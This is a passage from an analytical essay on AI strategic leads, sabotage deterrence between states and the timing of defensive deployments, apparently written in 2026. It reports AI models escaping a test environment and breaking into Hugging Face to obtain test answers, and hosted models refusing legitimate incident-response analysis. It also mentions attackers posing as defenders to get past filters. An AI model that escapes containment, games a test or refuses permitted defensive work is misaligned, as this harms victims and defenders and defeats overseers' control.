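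These arguments are about what technology would allow, not how likely anyone is to build such a regime. The regime would also work only if its AI systems reliably kept the goals people gave them. A careless rival is the actor least likely to have solved that problem, so it might lose control of its systems before it could lock anything in. The AI's own goals could then become permanent instead.

### What happened to earlier leads

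The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for 49 months, from July 1945 until a Soviet test in August 1949. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive advantage then and could in theory have used nuclear threats to stop every other nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The American government instead proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union opposed the plan.

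Delaney's distinction between a decisive and an overwhelming advantage may help explain the restraint. A decisive advantage lets a state get its way against any opponent, but only an overwhelming one lets it do so with negligible losses. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, and in a war it would have faced a large Soviet army in Europe.

An AI monopoly could last longer than the American nuclear monopoly did. AI may help its developers design better AI, an advantage that nuclear weapons didn't offer. A leader might also use its systems to find and disable a rival's project, whereas the United States didn't even know how close the Soviet Union was to testing a bomb.

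Theft might shorten a lead in AI more than it shortened the American lead in nuclear weapons. Soviet engineers spent years turning stolen designs into a bomb, but a thief who copies a model's weights has a finished product. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put leading AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 can withstand a determined operation by a major state. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model and improve it.

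Business history also suggests that a first mover's lead often doesn't last. In *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and identified the first company to sell each product. Earlier studies had found that pioneers usually kept a large market share, but many of those studies left out companies that no longer existed. Golder and Tellis found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed and only 11 percent still led their markets. The early market leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

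These pioneers sold things like nappies and cameras. Their products didn't help them invent the next one, and they couldn't attack competitors or forbid them to trade. The study is good evidence that later companies can learn from the first one and overtake it, but it provides little evidence about a first mover with the power to stop others from trying.

Leads in AI have been much shorter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-4 had topped the Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

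The seven-week figure is for individual models, and a company can lead for longer by replacing its own best model. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex in February, GPT-5.4 Pro in March and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, and each scored higher than the one before. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for these two models each span more than 10 points, so some of the 17 changes may be measurement error. More importantly, human researchers still did much of the work in this period, so the record can't show what happens once AI does most of it.

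### Whether AI research can already feed itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate how strongly AI progress feeds on itself. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps people find better algorithms, but good ideas also become harder to find. In their model, progress accelerates without any extra staff or chips only if

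$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, and $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index. The 6.5, which comes from past models, is the number of points a model gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the fraction equals 1 and $u$ has to exceed 15 percent.

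Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence about $u$, so they estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the older model came out, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points puts $u$ at about 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they conclude that the loop is not currently strong enough to sustain itself.

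The result depends on which estimates are used. In a survey by METR, which tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put $u$ at only 2 to 4 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent from Anthropic's survey. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues expect $u$ to keep rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

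A loop below the threshold can still extend a lead. In the same model, a $u$ of 9 percent would eventually more than double the progress that a developer gets from adding staff and chips. The gap grows if one leading developer reserves a much better AI model for its own researchers, but not necessarily if they all have similar AI, because then they all benefit.

An acceleration could also stop well short of dominance. Research needs chips for experiments, and code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve first at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly at messier tasks. To dominate others, a state would need AI that is good at many messy tasks, from running factories to predicting what an enemy will do. Still, Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small difference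 in technical skill between developers could become a large difference in power.

### Sabotage as a check on the leader

Katzke and Futerman warned that rivals might attack a superintelligence project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such attacks could deter states from seeking a decisive lead. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

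- spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings
- secretly degrading training runs or making chips fail more often
- openly attacking data centres or their power plants with malicious software
- bombing data centres or power plants
- attacking many data centres at once, or threatening targets unrelated to AI

They think defence is much harder than attack. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a disloyal employee could still sabotage it. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the escalation ladder clear to one another, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

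Such threats would make the limits of a guardian's control less clear. If the careful actor's government can disable a foreign data centre, the competitor there isn't entirely beyond control, and blocking the careful actor at home carries less risk of permanent defeat. But that protection relies on threats that could start a war.

Delaney breaks the argument into three premises. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads, though he notes that the two countries could swap roles. He estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would use attacks to delay American AI development by at least six months. If that happened, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these figures,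 which are his personal judgments, gives about a 25 percent chance that all three premises hold.

He doubts that the standoff would be stable, mainly because it has no clear red line. A nuclear strike is a definite event, but a developer can add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, so no single step seems worth a war. Delaney answers that uncertainty can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, and it is probably more cautious as a result.

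The attacker may also fear retaliation, especially for bombing another country's territory. The leader may think its rival is bluffing, or spread its training across many sites that are hard to hit. Even if both sides stop, either might restart in secret, so Delaney thinks a lasting standoff would need reliable ways for each side to verify that the other is complying.

Another of his objections is less damaging to the case against permanent leads. China might hold off attacking because it expects to catch up quickly or steal the leading model. Deterrence would then fail, but if China were right, the attempt at domination would fail too. The 25 percent is therefore only part of the chance that something prevents a lasting lead.

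### Signs that a lead is becoming permanent

The earliest signs would appear in AI development. The gap between the leader and the next developer would widen in index points over several generations of models, even if it stayed the same in months. The leader would improve quickly without buying many more chips, and each extra point would raise its researchers' output by more than about 15 percent. It might also stop releasing its best models so competitors couldn't learn from them.

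Outsiders can't see much of this. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much computing power they use for training and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. They found no public data on the last of these. A guardian could require such figures only from the developers it covers.

A decisive advantage would show in other states' failures. Their attempts to steal or sabotage the leader's models would stop working, and their share of the world's chips and output would fall every year. Their submarines would no longer be safe from detection. They might also start to accept demands they would have refused a few years earlier.

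Lock-in would be visible in how the leading state governs itself. AI systems would replace soldiers and police, and a small group would gain sole power to change their instructions. New systems would have to be verified as loyal to that group before they could control anything. After that, neither a mutiny nor a ruler's death would reverse the lock-in.

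## Whether chances to deploy defences close for good

A block can do lasting harm even if no rival gains a permanent lead. The blocked project may have been the one that would produce a defence, like the vaccine in the pathogen case, and the chance to deploy it may pass before anyone has put it in place.

### The timing condition

Let $H$ be the length of the hold, $D$ the time the careful actor needs to build the defence and put it into use, and $L$ the rival's lag. Count all three from the day the careful actor could have started. The defence arrives before the threat if

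$$H + D < L$$

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and wants to use it to find and fix flaws in the programs hospitals use. The work would take four months. A rival plans to publish a similar model in five months, and criminals could use that one to attack the hospitals. A guardian holds the developer's model because it could also help attackers. Without the hold, the fixes would be finished a month before the rival publishes. If the hold lasts more than a month, they will be late.

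Nobody would know the lag so exactly. If it is equally likely to be anything from three to nine months, the defence has an 83 percent chance of being in time without a hold, 67 percent after a one-month hold and 33 percent after a three-month hold.

A hold can also lengthen the lag if the rival copies the leader, because the rival then has less to copy. If each month of the hold slows the rival by half a month, the longest safe hold in the example doubles to two months. The condition applies only to defences that need the blocked work. The hospitals can still back up their records and disconnect old machines during the hold, and no guardian has a reason to stop them.

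### The Hugging Face refusals

In July 2026, safety filters delayed Hugging Face's defence against an attack that had already begun. Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Between 9 and 13 July, AI agents broke into part of its systems and reached some internal data and login credentials. According to *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in. The agents had left a record of more than 17,000 actions, and the security team wanted an AI model to read it and work out what the agents had touched.

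The team first tried leading models hosted by their developers. The analysis required sending the attacker's real commands, and the developers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't send the stolen credentials in the record outside the company.

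Hugging Face did not at first name the models that had refused a large part of the work. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

The team also didn't know who was attacking. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability without its usual filters to measure the most they could do. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) suggests that OpenAI understood little at first. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had come across, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and only then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

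The filters had therefore restricted the defender, while the attacker ran without them. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives verified defenders models that refuse fewer security tasks.

The refusals were in effect a very short hold, which ended when the team found another model. The team was partly lucky, because Z.ai had released that model, GLM-5.2, only about a month earlier. Without it, the team could still have tried an older model or read the record by hand, so the refusals probably risked a delay of days rather than months. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for the time the team lost.

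A guardian's block would differ from these refusals in more than its wider reach. No rival developer used the refusals to get ahead, because the attack had begun before Hugging Face asked for help and the agents were only trying to get test answers. Hugging Face also did not permanently lose its chance to deploy defences. It shut the agents out, replaced the credentials and could still improve its defences afterwards.

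A second company, OpenCode, which makes software that helps programmers use AI agents, reported similar trouble in October. It confirmed on 17 October that somebody had broken into an old system the night before. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* quotes the company's statement that this affected 1.4 percent of the users of one of its services. The evidence that AI models refused to help the company is thinner. It comes from co-founder Dax Raad, cited in UA.News' *Incydent w OpenCode Console dotknął 1,4% użytkowników*, which relays a TechCrunch report. He said that attackers kept trying to get in for 48 hours and that the models his team used to examine malicious code began to refuse. The team later gained access to an OpenAI programme for verified defenders, which he said helped.

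### The dispute over loosening the filters

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded that every defender needs powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, similarly saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue's company depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in his conclusion, but that doesn't make his account of the refusals wrong.

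In June, the same administration had pushed in the other direction. Forlini reports that it used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after hearing that somebody had bypassed Fable's filters on hacking tasks. Within about six weeks, Anthropic was in trouble first because its filters stopped too little and then because they stopped too much.

Developers hesitate to loosen safeguards because hackers in recent attacks had passed off their requests to AI models as legitimate defence work, according to the news outlet CNA. A filter that accepted every claim to be a defender would let these attackers through. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told the outlet that restricting defenders puts them at a disadvantage as long as attackers can get capable models elsewhere. The analyst Shrenik Kothari answered that developers should control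 who gets which abilities instead of removing the safeguards.

Kothari's answer fits the facts better than removing the filters for everyone, because a company can check a defender's identity more reliably than a filter can guess it from a piece of malicious code. But checking takes time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted four days, so a defender who applied on the first day and waited a week for approval would have got access after it ended. Hugging Face and OpenCode both gained trusted access only after their trouble had started. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run on their own machines before any incident, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

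Some American policymakers want to ban Chinese models from the country. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that such a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused. This complicates the case for extending a guardian's reach to everyone. Complete reach would end displacement, but a defender whom the guardian wrongly refused would have nowhere else to go. A guardian with complete reach would therefore need to offer a quick way to appeal, which matters less when people can turn to someone else.

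The refusals may also have sent some customers to Chinese developers. CNA reports fears of this in the United States, but GLM-5.2 was already gaining users because it was cheap and nearly as good as the American models. Nobody has published figures on how many companies switched because of a refusal.

### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic has tried to create a defensive window. In April 2026, it announced Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026), which gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview. It had withheld the model from the public because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the timing condition, $H$ was close to zero for the chosen defenders, while everyone else faced a hold with no fixed end.

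Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, improved much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic says serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, but this early in the programme that average probably came mostly from quick repairs, since slow ones were still unfinished. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

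The count for flaws of every severity shows how the backlog grew. The May figures come from a copy of Anthropic's public dashboard that Openwall (2026), a security site, circulated on a mailing list, and the November figures from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps online:

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known fixes | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
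| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Between these dates, maintainers fixed about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 150. At that rate of fixing, clearing the 4,458 reports still open in November would take almost four years, even if no new ones arrived. The true backlog could be much smaller, because some of the more than 3,200 reports sent without an independent check are false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But a published fix protects only users who install it, and the dashboard doesn't count installations.

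Anthropic's own figures may also be unreliable. The security company VulnCheck found 421 fixes reported on the dashboard but only 202 in the detailed list behind it. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic wants people to trust it without seeing the details.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants, including operators of power, water and health services. It predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Even on the six-month forecast, a single flaw easily meets the timing condition if its fix takes two weeks to make and three months to reach most users, but clearing the whole backlog would take years too long. Defenders must therefore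 choose which flaws to fix first, and a guardian that considers only one flaw at a time would badly overestimate how long it can hold something.

The window may also be shorter than Anthropic thinks. Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, attackers using those other models were not behind, and Glasswing's partners had no head start. Anthropic accepts that public models can already find many flaws, though it says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting them. The break-in at Hugging Face, only five weeks after Anthropic's forecast, suggests that OpenAI was already close behind, though OpenAI had not released the more capable of the models it named.

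Some evidence suggests that the window for deploying defences was still open in mid-2026. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity discussed data for the first half of the year. The number of published flaws had risen steeply, but the number that attackers used had not grown from year to year. The data cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and they end before the July break-in.

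OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak and puts more effort into writing the fixes. OpenAI's June announcement, *Daybreak* (2026), reports that customers' reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed since March. An expert team also worked with open-source maintainers for five days and completed dozens of fixes. At the start of November, OpenAI's *Daybreak* page reported that OpenAI and its partners had identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects through this open-source work and produced 661 fixes, of which maintainers had accepted 458.

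That is 24 percent of the issues, twice the share on Anthropic's dashboard. The two companies count different things, and OpenAI's projects had volunteered to take part, so the comparison can't show which programme is better. But maintainers may plausibly work faster when a report comes with a tested fix. Anthropic found that businesses using one of its public models had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and it says they were this fast because they were repairing their own code. In both programmes, people with enough time and authority to make repairs now seem scarcer than AI that can find the flaws.

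OpenAI widened access after the July incident. In August it announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that more security companies could build its models into their products, and it has since promised a billion dollars' worth of subsidised access over six months. A small hospital can benefit through its security supplier without applying to OpenAI itself.

### Adaptation buffers

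The AI policy researcher Helen Toner described the idea behind such programmes a year earlier, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She calls the time it takes widely available models to catch up with the best ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people already know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI, and can prepare.

She argues that the buffer has to end because the cost of matching a given level of ability keeps falling. Something that once needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a powerful home computer only a couple of years later. To keep one dangerous ability out of everyone's hands, a government would have to monitor ever smaller computers, and its controls would become more invasive and less effective each year.

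She proposes lengthening the buffer at both ends. Limited controls on the spread of new models can delay when everybody has the ability. Preparation can also start earlier with better forecasts, for example from trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. For biology, she suggests preparations such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing medicines that work against many viruses.

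Most of these preparations don't need the newest AI at all. If a forecast comes $w$ months before the leading developer has the dangerous ability, a defence of this kind is in time whenever

$$D < L + w$$

In this case, with a lag of five months and a warning of six, a stockpile that takes ten months to build is ready in time, however long the guardian holds the developer's model. It would be five months late if work began only when the model was finished. A guardian can therefore accept longer holds if governments have prepared early, and it should be most careful with projects whose defensive use nothing else can replace.

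A guardian could lengthen the buffer by blocking public release while letting defenders use the model, as Anthropic did. If the guardian blocked training instead, defenders would have no model to use, and the buffer would shrink unless the block also slowed rivals.

Toner acknowledges that buffers may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, or power grid operators could turn out to be very slow to change. She is also less hopeful about AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

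OpenAI said after the July incident that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as its own. If so, the buffer for hacking is short, which is consistent with the six-to-seven-month lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models on hacking tasks.

### Windows that reopen and windows that may not

Missing a window is much worse if it never opens again. Software windows usually reopen. A company that misses the date can still install the fix a month later and is then protected against that flaw, although it can't get stolen data back. A leaked pathogen or a published model is different, because people can't recall what has spread:

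| What has happened | What a late defence can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use a flaw in software | Close the flaw on every machine that gets the fix | Theft and damage before the fix |
| A new pathogen leaks and spreads | Protect people who haven't caught it | Deaths, and perhaps the pathogen's permanent presence |
| A developer publishes dangerous model weights | Protect the likely targets | The copies on private computers |
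| One state starts cooling the planet alone | Bring the programme under joint control, if that state agrees | The danger of a sudden halt, for as long as greenhouse gas levels stay high |

With a pathogen, a delay does more harm the longer it lasts. If cases double every five days, an outbreak is 64 times larger after a month. A vaccine that arrives then still helps, but the chance to stop the outbreak while it was small has passed.

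Publishing a model's weights ends some chances to deploy defences but not others. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* (April 2025) warns that once capable models run on local machines, nobody can detect misuse or enforce safety filters on them. That loss is probably permanent. But defenders can still reduce the harm from a model that finds software flaws by fixing the flaws it can find. This is much harder for a model that helps people make new pathogens, because there is no general fix for the human body's vulnerability to them.

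The permanence of published weights also helped Hugging Face, because Z.ai could not have withdrawn GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face's machines and no filter on a remote server could interrupt the company's work. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that how openly each model is released should depend on an assessment of its risks, and finds that developers have no common standard for this. A guardian could also assess each release by its risks and be strictest about those that would help attackers in ways defenders can't repair later.

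Whether the window reopens can reverse a guardian's decision. In the example with $A$ and $W$, holding the project for one period gained 4.01. Suppose the project would also produce a defence, the hold lasts a month, and the lag is again between three and nine months. The hold then raises the chance of missing the window by 17 percentage points. If a late defence means a loss of 10 to the world because the window soon reopens, the expected loss is about 1.7, and the guardian should still hold the project. If it means a loss of 50 because the window never reopens, the expected loss is about 8.3, and the guardian should permit the project. The two choices are equally good when a late defence means a loss of about 24.

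### How common the permanent kind is

Nobody has counted how often a missed defensive window stays closed. The well-known cases can't supply the answer, because people remember disasters and forget the threats that a late defence still contained. Researchers would need to list new dangerous abilities as they appear, before anyone knows how they turn out, and follow each one for several years. For every ability they would record:

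- when the first developer had it, and when a rival or the public did
- when work on a defence began, and when the defence protected half and then nine tenths of the people or machines at risk
- whether a block, a filter or a lack of staff caused any delay
- how much harm happened before the defence was in place, and how much of it people could later repair

The second item needs better data than the current programmes publish. Anthropic and OpenAI count fixes, but the risk depends on how many machines have installed them, and the last tenth of machines may take far longer than the first half. Software companies could measure installations from the version numbers that programs report when they check for updates.

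AI developers could measure the delays their filters cause by sampling refused security requests, finding out which came from real defenders, and asking those defenders how long the refusal delayed them and what they used instead. Hugging Face's account would be more useful if it included the length of the delay. A guardian would have to keep the same records for its holds.

A small sample would be misleading. If researchers followed 30 missed windows and all reopened, the true share that closes for good could still be almost 10 percent. If they followed 100 and ten stayed closed, the plausible range would be roughly 6 to 17 percent. Researchers would find hundreds of cases in software within a year, but nearly all of those windows would probably reopen. Pathogen leaks are so rare that counting them would take decades, and researchers would have to rely on models of how diseases spread and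 on exercises that measure how fast a country can make and distribute a vaccine.
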